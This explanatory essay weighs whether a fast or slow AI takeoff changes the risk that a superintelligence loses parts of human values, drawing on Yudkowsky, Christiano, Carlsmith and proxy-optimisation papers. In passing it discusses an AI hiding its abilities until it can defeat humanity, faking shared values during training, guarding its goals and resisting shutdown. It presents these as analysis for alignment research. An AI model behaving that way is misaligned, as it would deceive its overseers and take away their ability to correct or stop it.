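# Fast or slow AI takeoff, and whether the complexity of human values survives it

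## What do "takeoff speed" and "complexity of value" mean?

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it will last, with guesses from a few hours to many decades. They also disagree about what a superintelligence would do. Human values have many parts, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in *Complexity of value* (2016) that a superintelligence whose goals lack even one of them may create a future worth almost nothing. Is such a loss more likely if the takeoff lasts days or months than if it lasts years or decades?

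Yudkowsky had given much the same warning years earlier in a blog essay. One reader objected in a comment that the warning applies in full only to a "hard" takeoff, in which the first superintelligence never has to compete with anything. Whether the objection is right depends on what "hard takeoff" covers and what it means for a value to survive, and people in this debate use both expressions in several ways.

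### Takeoff speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. A simpler division, good enough for most purposes, counts minutes to months as fast (or "hard") and years to decades as slow (or "soft"). Bostrom's moderate class includes takeoffs from both categories, so it helps to know which length a writer means.

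Measuring takeoff in calendar time requires a start and an end, and neither is clearly defined. An AI system might write software better than almost anyone several years before it could run a laboratory, and takeoff could be dated from either point. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay that recounts the best-known debate on the subject, reports that Yudkowsky expects takeoff to last anywhere between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts measuring.

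His opponent in that debate was Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). In his 2018 post "Takeoff speeds", Christiano avoided the problem with endpoints by using world economic output to measure takeoff. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval, at about 19% a year, before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expects a slow takeoff, and also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

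The word "complete" carries most of the weight. Any year in which output doubles is also the last year of a four-year stretch in which output at least doubles, unless the economy shrank beforehand. The test would therefore be trivial if the two intervals could overlap, and the four-year doubling has to be over before the one-year doubling starts. Two histories with illustrative numbers show the difference:

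- Output grows by 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% in successive years, then by 100%. It has already multiplied by about 2.6 when the explosive year begins, so the takeoff is slow.
- Output grows by 3%, 3%, 4% and 6%, then by 100%. It has risen by only about 17% when the explosive year begins, so the takeoff is fast.

If superintelligence arrives at the end of the slow history, the takeoff has taken five years, which Bostrom would call "moderate". A transcript in which Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss the post has the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". This is consistent because people who expect a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense expect AI to transform the economy well before superintelligence exists, while those who expect a fast one think the world will look fairly ordinary until shortly before it does.

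Economic output is an imperfect measure of AI ability, though, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives two of Yudkowsky's reasons. Regulators can keep useful AI off the market for years, as they might with self-driving cars, so that abilities grow while output barely changes. An AI could also hide its abilities. Suppose its effective IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it thinks it needs 800 to defeat humanity. Its best plan may be to pretend to be less intelligent for a year. In either case, the takeoff could count as fast by Christiano's test even if progress in the laboratory were steady.

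That is one sign that "takeoff speed" covers several separate facts. One is how long the takeoff lasts. Another is whether ability jumps along the way, meaning that a large gain arrives in one step with nothing slightly weaker before it. Yudkowsky's example is the nuclear bomb, because no weaker bomb of the same kind came before it. Christiano replies that anyone who can build something impressive could usually have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. A third fact is whether one project pulls far ahead of the rest. That could produce a singleton, a single agent or body with lasting control over the world's direction. Otherwise the outcome is multipolar, and many powerful agents go on competing or bargaining.

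People usually picture a fast takeoff as short, sudden and controlled by one actor, and a slow one as long, gradual and involving many actors. An example from the Astral Codex Ten essay, with some arithmetic added here, shows that these features need not occur together. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Its growth rate never changes, so there is no sudden jump, yet in one year its score goes from 66 to 200 and society changes completely. If 100 stands for human level and 200 for superintelligence (all the numbers here are illustrative), the takeoff lasts about seven and a half months. Now suppose the leading project has a rival on the same curve. The leader's score is only about 10% higher if the rival is one month behind, but about 73% higher if the rival is six months behind. This takeoff is therefore both short and smooth, and the shape of the curve doesn't determine whether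 any one actor ends up in control.

The duration of a takeoff does affect control. If scores tripled every ten years instead, a six-month lead would be worth only about 6%. But a state with a monopoly on advanced AI could also become a singleton over thirty years. The objection about hard takeoffs is about competition, so it depends on whether one AI gets far ahead of its rivals, however long that takes. Arguments about having time to notice mistakes depend on duration. Learning about dangerous systems by testing weaker ones requires that there be no large jump between the two.

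### Complexity of value

*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* describes complexity of value as the thesis that the things people care about do not compress to one simple rule or a few. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because one line of code prints them. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The post's title distinguishes complexity of value from complexity of outcome, because a short rule can generate a very intricate world without generating anything that anyone wants.

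A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something a person wants as a means to something else, as most people want money. The list of human values would be much shorter if nearly all of them were only means to one or two others. Yudkowsky tests this idea on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. A little more freedom tends to make people happier, so an AI with little power whose only goal was human happiness might give people more freedom. A very powerful AI with the same goal could instead keep an enormous number of brains at maximum happiness with no freedom at all. Anyone who thinks that outcome leaves something out values freedom as more than a means to happiness.

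Happiness is also hard to specify. Yudkowsky imagines a designer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction a human in a convincing simulation. The designer objects that the relationships in the simulation are fake, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer from the designer adds something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky calls this a very bad example that may still give the right intuition, which seems fair because he invented the dialogue.

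Yudkowsky also argues that clever attempts to reduce human values to a simple principle should fail because hardly any string of 1,000 bytes compresses to 990 bytes. He puts the share at fewer than 1 in 1,024, which is true but far too generous. That is roughly the share for saving ten bits, and the share for saving ten bytes is fewer than 1 in 10^24. His inference is weaker than it looks, because the count applies to strings picked at random, whereas human values came from evolution and culture, and a process with simple rules can produce complicated results. Yudkowsky accepts that a short program might, in principle, find something close to human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until one produced a species like ours. He sets that program aside because it would need an absurd amount of computing and would create and discard vast numbers of thinking beings. This leaves the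 practical claim that there is no short specification that people could both find and acceptably use. Frankena's list supports that claim better than the counting argument does.

The claim also applies only to an AI that gets no further information from people once its makers finish it. An instruction such as "find out what these people want, and do that" might still be fairly short, because the people would supply the detail. Complexity of value rules out writing the goal by hand. An AI might still learn the goal, though this may be difficult for other reasons.

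The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and terminal goals can vary independently, so a highly capable AI could pursue almost any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. In its weak form, the claim is only that such an agent exists somewhere among all possible designs. A stronger form adds that the agent need not be twisted or inefficient. Neither form implies anything about which goals developers will actually produce, and orthogonality alone does not make a good AI hard to build. If goodness took only one line of code, a careful team could write that line even though paperclip maximizers were also possible.

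If human values are complex, that easy way out isn't available, and Yudkowsky explains why by contrasting values with knowledge. Finding the truth has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains for problems like finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and the same brains later worked out general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on a varied set of moral problems may still go wrong on the next unfamiliar one, even while its factual beliefs generalize well. This doesn't establish the fragility of value, the further claim that omitting one part of human values can destroy most of a future's worth. Human values could take a long time to describe and still tolerate a few omissions.

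### What it would be for values to survive

An AI can represent human values, meaning that it can predict what people would praise, regret or refuse. To act on those values, it must also let them guide its choices, including choices that nobody is checking. A contributor to *fragility of value vs llms*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, drew this distinction in reply to someone who had argued from how well large language models (AI systems that learn by predicting text) understand human values. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer could understand a person's values perfectly well and keep making paperclips, just as a person can understand the paperclip maximizer without sharing its goal. The contributor also guessed that the models' own values are something like predicting text accurately, which the distinction doesn't establish. The distinction is still sound, and good answers to moral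 questions are, on their own, evidence only that an AI can represent human values.

People usually care most about whether the future contains what human values aim at, such as friendship, discovery, and beings who enjoy their lives. An AI that acts on human values might fail to bring this about because a rival defeats it or because it is wrong about the facts. Conversely, AI systems with quite different goals might leave humanity a planet as part of a bargain, or competition might preserve curiosity because curious agents win. "Value loss" means an outcome where the forces shaping the future are no longer directed at much of what humans care about. It would make a good future unlikely, but some valuable things could survive by luck or as a side effect.

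Values also change without AI. Value drift is gradual change in the values that guide a person, an AI system or a society, and some drift is welcome. For example, a woman who grew up believing that foreigners' suffering counts for less might travel, read, lose a few arguments, and come to think that it counts the same. She has given up one value by applying others she already held, such as fairness and a wish to believe what is true, and her younger self might have accepted each step. A man whose outlook changes because of a brain parasite has undergone a different kind of change, even if he is content with the result.

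The two cases differ in the source of the change. People have standards for improving their own values, and those standards could also be lost. An AI that permanently enforced the moral opinions of a single year would preserve those opinions but remove the means of correcting them, which many people would consider a serious loss in itself.

The distinction is not always clear. Two people with similar values may reflect and reach different conclusions, and the order in which they meet the arguments may matter, so there may be no single answer to what humanity would value on reflection. Approval after the fact also proves little, because victims of skilful manipulation tend to approve of their new opinions. A better test is whether the person would have agreed to the change beforehand, fully understanding how it would happen.

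## Would losing one part of human values ruin the future?

The best-known argument that losing one part of human values would ruin the future is Yudkowsky's 2009 blog essay. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is steered by something that has inherited human morals in reliable detail. The inheritance has to include what he calls metamorals, the standards people apply when they revise their morals. He pictures a good future as one in which strange beings trade unimaginable goods and live lives that no one alive today could follow. If the inheritance fails, he expects something much duller, such as a universe full of paperclips.

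To show how much damage one omission could do, he describes three minds that have nearly all of human values:

- One lacks boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience available and replays it until the end of time.
- Another wants the feelings people enjoy most but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels as if it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, and it has done none of these things.
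- The last places no value on conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

A superintelligence might be expected to notice that replaying one experience forever is a mistake. Yudkowsky's answer is that it would judge the matter by the goals it has, and by those goals nothing has gone wrong. Exploring is useful to almost any agent, but only up to a point. Someone with 1,000 dinners ahead of her and 20 restaurants to choose from (illustrative numbers) should try each a few times and then eat at the best one for the remaining 900 or so. Real diners get tired of the place, because they want variety for its own sake. An agent that wants variety only as a way of finding the best option stops exploring once the search no longer pays. (Competition between agents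 might produce something like boredom anyway, which is a separate question.)

Yudkowsky claims that human values have more than one part whose loss alone would ruin the future, but he doesn't claim this of every part. He never set out the full argument in one place. He estimated that it depends on three-quarters of what he had written for the blog, so most readers have to judge it mainly by the three cases.

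### Evidence from psychology

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) begin *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* with a thought experiment, then look for firmer evidence than thought experiments can give. In it, a genie will return in fifty years and enforce, literally and forever, whatever consistent moral principles people give it. They suspect that every moral theory proposed so far, not just the pursuit of happiness, would have consequences its supporters didn't want.

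They also cite experiments which suggest that people don't know their own values well. In one, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, then asked him to explain his choice. Very few of the men noticed. Those who didn't explained a preference they had never expressed, and some praised a woman's smile when they had chosen a solemn face. In another study, the word "walk" reached only the right half of a patient's brain, which surgeons had disconnected from the left. He got up and walked, then explained that he wanted a drink from the fridge.

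Moral judgments seem no more transparent. According to Muehlhauser and Helm, they shift with the smell of fresh bread, with a bad smell too faint to notice, and with whether people feel clean. Studies of cleanliness have a mixed replication record, but they aren't the only evidence. Work on the brain suggests that at least two systems assign value to actions. One favors actions that were rewarded before, and the other favors actions expected to bring about a particular outcome. Both keep adjusting, and the brain usually measures value against a moving reference point, such as what a person thinks she already owns.

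This is good evidence that people can't simply report their values, so any list they write down will have gaps. It is much weaker evidence on whether a gap would be ruinous. People whose judgments are unstable in these ways still live decent lives, although none of them has the power to rearrange galaxies. Muehlhauser and Helm leave the matter open. They suggest giving an AI the values people would have if they knew more and had reflected properly, which might turn out simpler than the values people have now. One of the unsolved problems they list is how well human values would tolerate errors in this process.

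### Adding and multiplying

Whether losing one part of human values would ruin the future depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a future's worth has ten equally weighted parts, each scored from 0 to 1. Its worth could be the average of the scores, so that the parts add, or their product. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Future | Worth if the parts add | Worth if the parts multiply |
|---|---|---|
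| Every part at full strength | 100% | 100% |
| One part missing | 90% | 0% |
| One part at half strength | 95% | 50% |
| Every part at 90% of full strength | 90% | 35% |

Losing one part is a modest setback if the parts add (middle column) and a catastrophe if they multiply (right-hand column). When the parts multiply, many small errors together also cause a large loss, as the last row shows. The middle column assumes equal weights. If one part carries 80% of the weight, losing it leaves only 20% of the worth.

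Yudkowsky's three minds don't all fit the same form. For the mind that lacks boredom, the result depends on how worth adds up across experiences. Suppose a future has room for 1,000 experiences. A varied future has 1,000 different ones worth 1 each, while the mind without boredom fills all 1,000 places with one experience worth 2. If every repeat counts in full, the repetitive future scores 2,000, twice as much as the varied one. If repeats count for nothing, it scores 2, which is 99.8% less than the varied one. People disagree about which way of counting is right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports that some of his friends would accept repeated optimal experiences, or optimal experiences inside a simulation, though either would ruin the future by Yudkowsky's standards.

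The value of a mind with feelings about nothing looks more like a sum with several terms missing. If a man dies wrongly believing that his wife loved him and that his life's research was sound, most people would say his life went worse than he thought, but few would say it was worth nothing, because he did enjoy it. Such a mind likewise has pleasure without friendship or discovery. Someone who thinks pleasure is a small part of a good life can still conclude that most of the value is gone, but that follows from how much weight they give each part, and it would hold even if the parts simply add.

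The idea that values multiply, so that losing one reduces the total to zero, fits much better in the case of a mind that doesn't value conscious experience. Love, play, understanding and beauty all seem to need somebody there to have them, so without consciousness they would all be lost. Even here a few people disagree, and some find an empty world of forests and ruins beautiful. This case is the best example of a value that multiplies, but it is also the one Yudkowsky is least sure could occur.

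### How demanding is a great future?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) apply the multiplying model to the future as a whole. They set extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve at 1, and call a future mostly great if it scores at least 0.5. On this scale, if a future scores below 0.5, a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction is better than getting that future for certain.

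In their toy model, a future's worth is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, and the best one in a thousand scores about 0.48. Further arithmetic shows the effect of multiplying the factors. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half the score of the best one in a thousand. If worth were the average of the same five factors, about 69% would reach half of the corresponding score.

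The result also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. If a society that handled one factor well always handled the others equally well, the average future would be worth about 0.17, more than five times as much. That seems at least partly realistic, because the same habits of careful argument would help with many moral problems.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think there are many ways a single flaw could greatly reduce the value of the future. A rich, free and peaceful society of a hundred billion very happy people might still mistreat digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or allocate the resources of space wastefully. They note that most past societies tolerated slavery, the subjugation of women or other great wrongs, often without seeing them as wrong. They also compare such a future to a person whose life goes well in every way except that she has severe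 chronic pain. Her life may be much closer in value to an ordinary life than to the best lives. This supports the idea that one problem can do disproportionate damage, though hardly anyone would say her life had no value.

Their other argument supposes that value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use, and it doesn't depend on multiplying factors. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a flourishing civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value possible. Even a civilization that used all the galaxies within reach could fall far short if the best uses of matter are many times better than typical good ones.

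Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it may only move the problem to cap the value humanity can add at a level low enough for one happy solar system to get more than halfway there. If good and bad things have separate caps of equal size, one solar system's worth of misery takes a future more than halfway to the limit on badness. A civilization spanning billions of galaxies would contain that much misery if a minute fraction of it went wrong, and it would then lose more than half of the achievable value. Views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the cap avoid this problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views implausible, partly because a tiny shift in a vast balance of good and bad could then turn a future as bad as extinction into a nearly perfect one.

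Most of these futures are nothing like Yudkowsky's paperclips, however. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that many would be wonderful in absolute terms. They lose most of their possible value only by comparison with something far better, and a person could reasonably fear the paperclips much more. A great future can also be a narrow target and still be likely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the same series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight.

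### Small errors and whole omissions

Each of Yudkowsky's minds lacks some part of human values entirely. As Carlsmith notes, the AI researcher Katja Grace has objected that these are very particular ways of being slightly wrong. A person describing a face in words, she says, might forget the nostrils, and anything built to that description would look horrible. The faces produced by a machine-learning system trained on many photographs may be imperfect, but most of them look very much like faces. An AI that learned about human flourishing from a wide range of examples might likewise end up close enough for its errors to matter little.

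Grace also thinks the thought experiments are unfair to written descriptions. In them, one writer spends an hour imagining what goes wrong with somebody else's careless attempt, whereas a hundred people could spend a hundred years writing a description. She suspects the argument assumes a sudden takeover by an AI that keeps its first values forever. If people could keep correcting AI systems, the outcome would depend on how quickly they did so compared with how quickly the systems gained influence.

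The most serious reply to the face comparison is that an image generator produces pictures that resemble its examples, while an AI with a goal looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers search without constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they tend to get noise and strange patterns, even if the network recognizes ordinary photographs well. If an AI learned an idea of flourishing that was accurate across all its examples, the highest-scoring outcome could still be one nobody would want. But constraints that keep the search close to realistic images give much more recognizable results. An AI could similarly stay near familiar situations, or go on learning about human values as it became more capable.

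Another reply is that nobody has defined "close". Two futures that look alike to an AI might differ in just the way that matters to people. A machine learning system may be able to learn what people consider similar, as Grace's comparison suggests, but people who can't state their own values will have trouble checking that it has.

An AI might also pretend to share human values during training. Training would then no longer pull its real goals toward human ones, and those goals could be almost anything. This is a reason to expect large errors in the AI's values, which could ruin the future even if small errors would not.

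### How hard does the AI push?

The difference between typical and highest-scoring faces is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize for it. Carlsmith bases the most general argument for fragility he can find on an extreme form of this law. Two slightly different sets of values give similar rankings over a limited range of familiar options, but a superintelligence would search a far larger range, where the rankings may diverge. The option that scores highest by its values might then be no better, by human values, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth roughly nothing. Carlsmith says this argument is far from airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the rankings diverge.

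He borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict moral rules all agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor, but you could predict little from this about what each group would do if it took its theory to the limit. The utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believers might sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

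The smaller the error in an AI's values, the more optimization it takes for the error to do damage. Paperclips have so little to do with human values that even a weak paperclip maximizer would make almost nothing people care about. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of honesty or helpfulness would behave well in most situations, and only a very thorough search would turn up the strange cases where its idea differs from the human one.

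Some goals also require an AI to change less of the world than others. An AI that wanted at least one paperclip could make it and leave everything else alone. An AI that cared even slightly about how things went by other people's standards might give them enough for a good life, unless its other goals outweighed this concern. Yudkowsky's argument applies most strongly to an agent that always wants more resources and gives no weight to what others want.

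Carlsmith also points out that the general argument applies to humans as well as AI, because people's values differ slightly too. Two people who both want to fill the universe with pleasure could have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might regard the other's ideal universe as a waste. Egoists would disagree even more, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that a person should trust nobody else with great power, and not even her own future self, who may have changed her mind after reading a book.

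Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many people with unlimited power would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are survivable. AI values may still be further from ours than other people's are. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, which might lead them to similar conclusions on reflection. But then the danger would come from the size of the difference, which doesn't support the claim that any small difference is ruinous.

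People have also never needed identical values to live together. Carlsmith attributes much of this to the balance of power, since no one person has been able to remake the universe to suit himself. But a balance of power among AI systems would not be enough on its own. If one wanted paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, they might keep each other in check without producing anything that people value.

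### What fragility requires

For the loss of one part of human values to ruin the future, a future without that part must lose most of its worth, and an AI's goals must omit the part or badly distort it. The AI must also push the world far enough toward those goals for the error to matter. Finally, anyone with better values must be unable to correct the error or keep a reasonable share of the future.

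How the parts of value combine does not depend on the speed of takeoff. If a good future needs conscious beings, it needs them whether superintelligence arrives in a week or in forty years. Whether repeated experiences count does not depend on the speed either. Someone who thinks there is, say, a 60% chance that human values contain a part whose loss would be ruinous should therefore use 60% for both fast and slow takeoff. Takeoff speed also does not affect how far people would agree with each other after reflection.

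The AI's power to push the world to extremes doesn't depend much on speed either, because a takeoff of any length ends in superintelligence. What it does with that power depends on its goals, including whether a modest amount of resources would satisfy it. Speed could affect how accurately those goals reflect human values, since a longer takeoff gives developers more time to find what they have missed. It could also affect whether anyone can still make corrections. Anyone arguing that a fast takeoff is worse for human values therefore has to show that it would leave larger gaps in the AI's goals or fewer chances to repair them.

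## Why might a fast takeoff lose the detail of human values?

The case for expecting a takeoff of minutes to months to be worse for human values than one of years or decades has five premises:

1. The first version of human values that developers write down for a powerful AI, or train into it, will be incomplete.
2. The AI's ability will grow faster than people can check what it is doing and correct it.
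3. The AI's behavior at low ability will be a poor guide to its behavior at high ability, so early tests won't reveal what is missing.
4. A capable agent will protect the goals it has, including the mistakes in them.
5. One project may gain lasting control, which would leave nobody with better values able to make up for the mistakes.

If all five are true and human values are fragile, the future loses most of its worth.

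Only the premise about checking depends directly on how long the takeoff lasts. An agent that protects its goals, for example, has the same reason to do so whether the takeoff lasts one week or thirty years. Speed affects the other three premises indirectly, because a slow takeoff gives developers more time to fill gaps, may give them more intermediate systems to test, and makes a lead of a few months less of an advantage.

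### Outrunning the people who check

Yudkowsky explained why he expects AI to outpace people in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In his post on hard takeoff, he starts with a fixed team of researchers improving an AI, whose ability y might rise in a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m is a constant. Under recursive self-improvement, the AI does the research, so its rate of improvement depends on its own ability. The equation becomes dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky expects a loop like this either to fizzle out or to explode. He thinks diminishing returns would produce a gentle rise at a human pace only by an unlikely coincidence.

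The equation alone doesn't show this. Ability doubles every 0.69/m units of time, so if m is 0.05, for example, it doubles every 14 years when the unit is a year and every 14 hours when the unit is an hour. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can calculate the speed. He argues instead from ways an AI could suddenly gain resources, such as renting or seizing 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that made it only ten times faster at improving itself, it would finish fifty years of planned work in five.

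Yudkowsky says a two-year takeoff would still support his argument, although the phrase "hard takeoff" suggests something faster and a simple division between months and years would class two years as slow. Two years may seem short to a government, but a two-gigahertz processor can carry out about 10^17 sequential steps in that time, which is a great deal of thinking. Hanson replied that if people could see the AI after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. People's ability to intervene therefore depends on when they notice the takeoff as well as on how long it lasts.

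AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* presents a more general version of the argument that doesn't depend on a secret project. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) The argument starts from the observation that people need time to notice a problem, understand it and make a choice that is better than random. If events move too quickly for that, people no longer have a meaningful part in choosing the future, and the future will probably be bad by their standards. Similarly, a car keeps moving while the driver reacts. For example, if a driver going 30 meters per second takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 45 meters before the driver touches the brake, however good the brakes are.

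"Speed" could mean how much faster AI systems act than the people they replace, how fast developers produce new AI systems, how fast AI invents other technologies, or how fast society changes. Takeoff speed is how quickly new AI systems gain ability. A system of fixed ability that makes thousands of decisions a second could also escape human checking, even during a takeoff that lasts forty years.

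The most doubtful step in the argument is from "people aren't steering" to "the future will be bad." AI Impacts lists the objection that deliberate steering may never have contributed much to civilization's survival. Another objection is that the argument would justify worrying about a wide range of technologies, many of which turned out fine. Both objections somewhat weaken the claim that speed is dangerous in itself. They are less convincing when something else is steering toward an incomplete set of goals, because then the result doesn't depend on luck.

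### What happens to the parts left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical account of why an AI with incomplete goals would often reduce what those goals omit, rather than just ignore it. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. People give the AI a proxy, a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps changing the world to score higher on it.

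Their example is a system that chooses what to show people online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy because those are the easiest to measure. The table follows the system along one possible path from an illustrative starting point, and no attribute can fall below zero.

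| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together, because the system is moving resources to attributes that had too few. Later they diverge, and the last step raises the proxy score by about 1% while reducing true utility by about 12%. Anyone who tested the system only between the first two rows would conclude that the proxy worked well. Behavior at low ability can thus mislead people about behavior at high ability, even if the system deceives no one. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote more generally that testing isn't enough to guarantee that an AI has taken on the right values.

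Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the AI could give up a little of that attribute, spend the resources on something in the proxy, and score higher.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss of utility can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction always makes it either impossible or worse than any given level of utility. This tends to be true when further increases in each attribute bring smaller benefits or take more resources. Then an AI optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition about directions fails, it is possible to construct an incomplete proxy that avoids this outcome.

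The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on how far the neglected attributes can fall. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. If neither attribute can fall below zero, the AI ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. That is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, but a gain for one that started with 2 of each. If beauty can instead fall to −100 (an illustrative figure), happiness rises only to about 4.32, while true utility drops to about −96. The AI makes this trade because the proxy doesn't count beauty.

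Neth also objects that the theorem excludes any utility function with a floor, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. His alternative condition is that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that every achievable world where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than when they started, whether or not utility has a floor.

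That condition is close to a fragility claim about the omitted attribute, so someone who doubts that human values are fragile can reject it. The mathematics adds a reason to expect an AI to drive an omitted value down to nothing instead of leaving it alone. The results describe only where this process ends, not how long it takes. A weak system might never get past the second row of the table, while a superintelligence could reach the last row soon after it gained the power to do so.

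### Changing the proxy in time

The same model includes a remedy that depends on speed. People can watch what the AI does and, at regular intervals, replace the proxy with the attributes where a little more resource would currently add the most true utility. In the table, these are revenue and engagement at the start, when a unit of resource does about twice as much good there as it does for diversity or well-being. At the second row, another unit would do equal good for any of the four, and people should stop the system or change its goal.

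As an illustration, suppose revenue and engagement each start at 3 and rise by 1 a month, and people check monthly. After two months, they see that true utility has reached 20. If they let the system continue for another month, they see true utility fall to 19.5 and can stop then. If the system works four times as fast, they find revenue and engagement at 7 at their first check, and true utility at 16, already below its starting level. They would need to check about once a week to do as well as before.

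Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that around any state there is a region where a well-chosen proxy still improves true utility, unless too many attributes are tied for most worthwhile. The AI must not leave that region between checks, so the rate at which it changes the world, multiplied by the time between checks, has to stay below a limit. This result is the clearest support for the premise about checking, because it shows that the same incomplete goal can help when the world changes slowly and be ruinous when it changes quickly.

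The remedy works only if the AI can't waste resources and people keep the ability to change its goal. If the AI might destroy a large amount of diversity for almost no revenue, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. Neth adds that to choose each new proxy, people must measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a less demanding policy of stopping the AI whenever things seem to be getting worse. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are improving, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, and it works only if the AI lets people switch it off.

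Another remedy is to make the AI leave the attributes that the proxy omits exactly as they are. Every gain on the proxy is then a real gain, however fast the takeoff. This is hard to specify because there are many such attributes and nobody has written them down.

### Errors in copying

So far the AI has had one goal, and only people have changed it. Under recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI designs or trains the next, and some detail of human values might be lost each time. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 generations and each passes on 98% of the detail it received. About 36% of the original detail would remain (0.98^50). If checks caught 90% of the errors, the loss per generation would fall to 0.2%, and about 90% of the detail would remain. If they caught only half, about 61% would remain.

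In this calculation, 50 generations lose as much detail in 50 days as in 50 years if the errors and the checks are the same. But the checks probably won't be the same. If people need a month to examine each generation, they can examine all 50 in a 50-year takeoff but only one in a 50-day takeoff.

A future can also lose a much larger share of its worth than of its detail. Suppose checks catch every error in nine-tenths of human values and none in the remaining tenth. About 94% of the total detail survives, but only 36% of the unchecked tenth does. If the parts of value multiply together, and that tenth is one of the parts, the future's worth also falls to 36%.

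The most questionable assumption is that each generation learns its goals only from the one before. Computers can copy a file 50 times without changing it. If developers keep the original material and train every generation on it directly, the fiftieth might be missing only the same 2% as the first. Errors build up when developers can't do this, for instance because a new design represents the world so differently that somebody has to translate the old goals.

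Some formal work supports the idea that small errors can grow. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies an agent that can rewrite itself at any time while nobody corrects it. The agent can earn between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step, and it values utility one step later only γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. If it sometimes makes choices that are worse than the best one by up to ε, the value lost by step t can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), up to everything it could have achieved.

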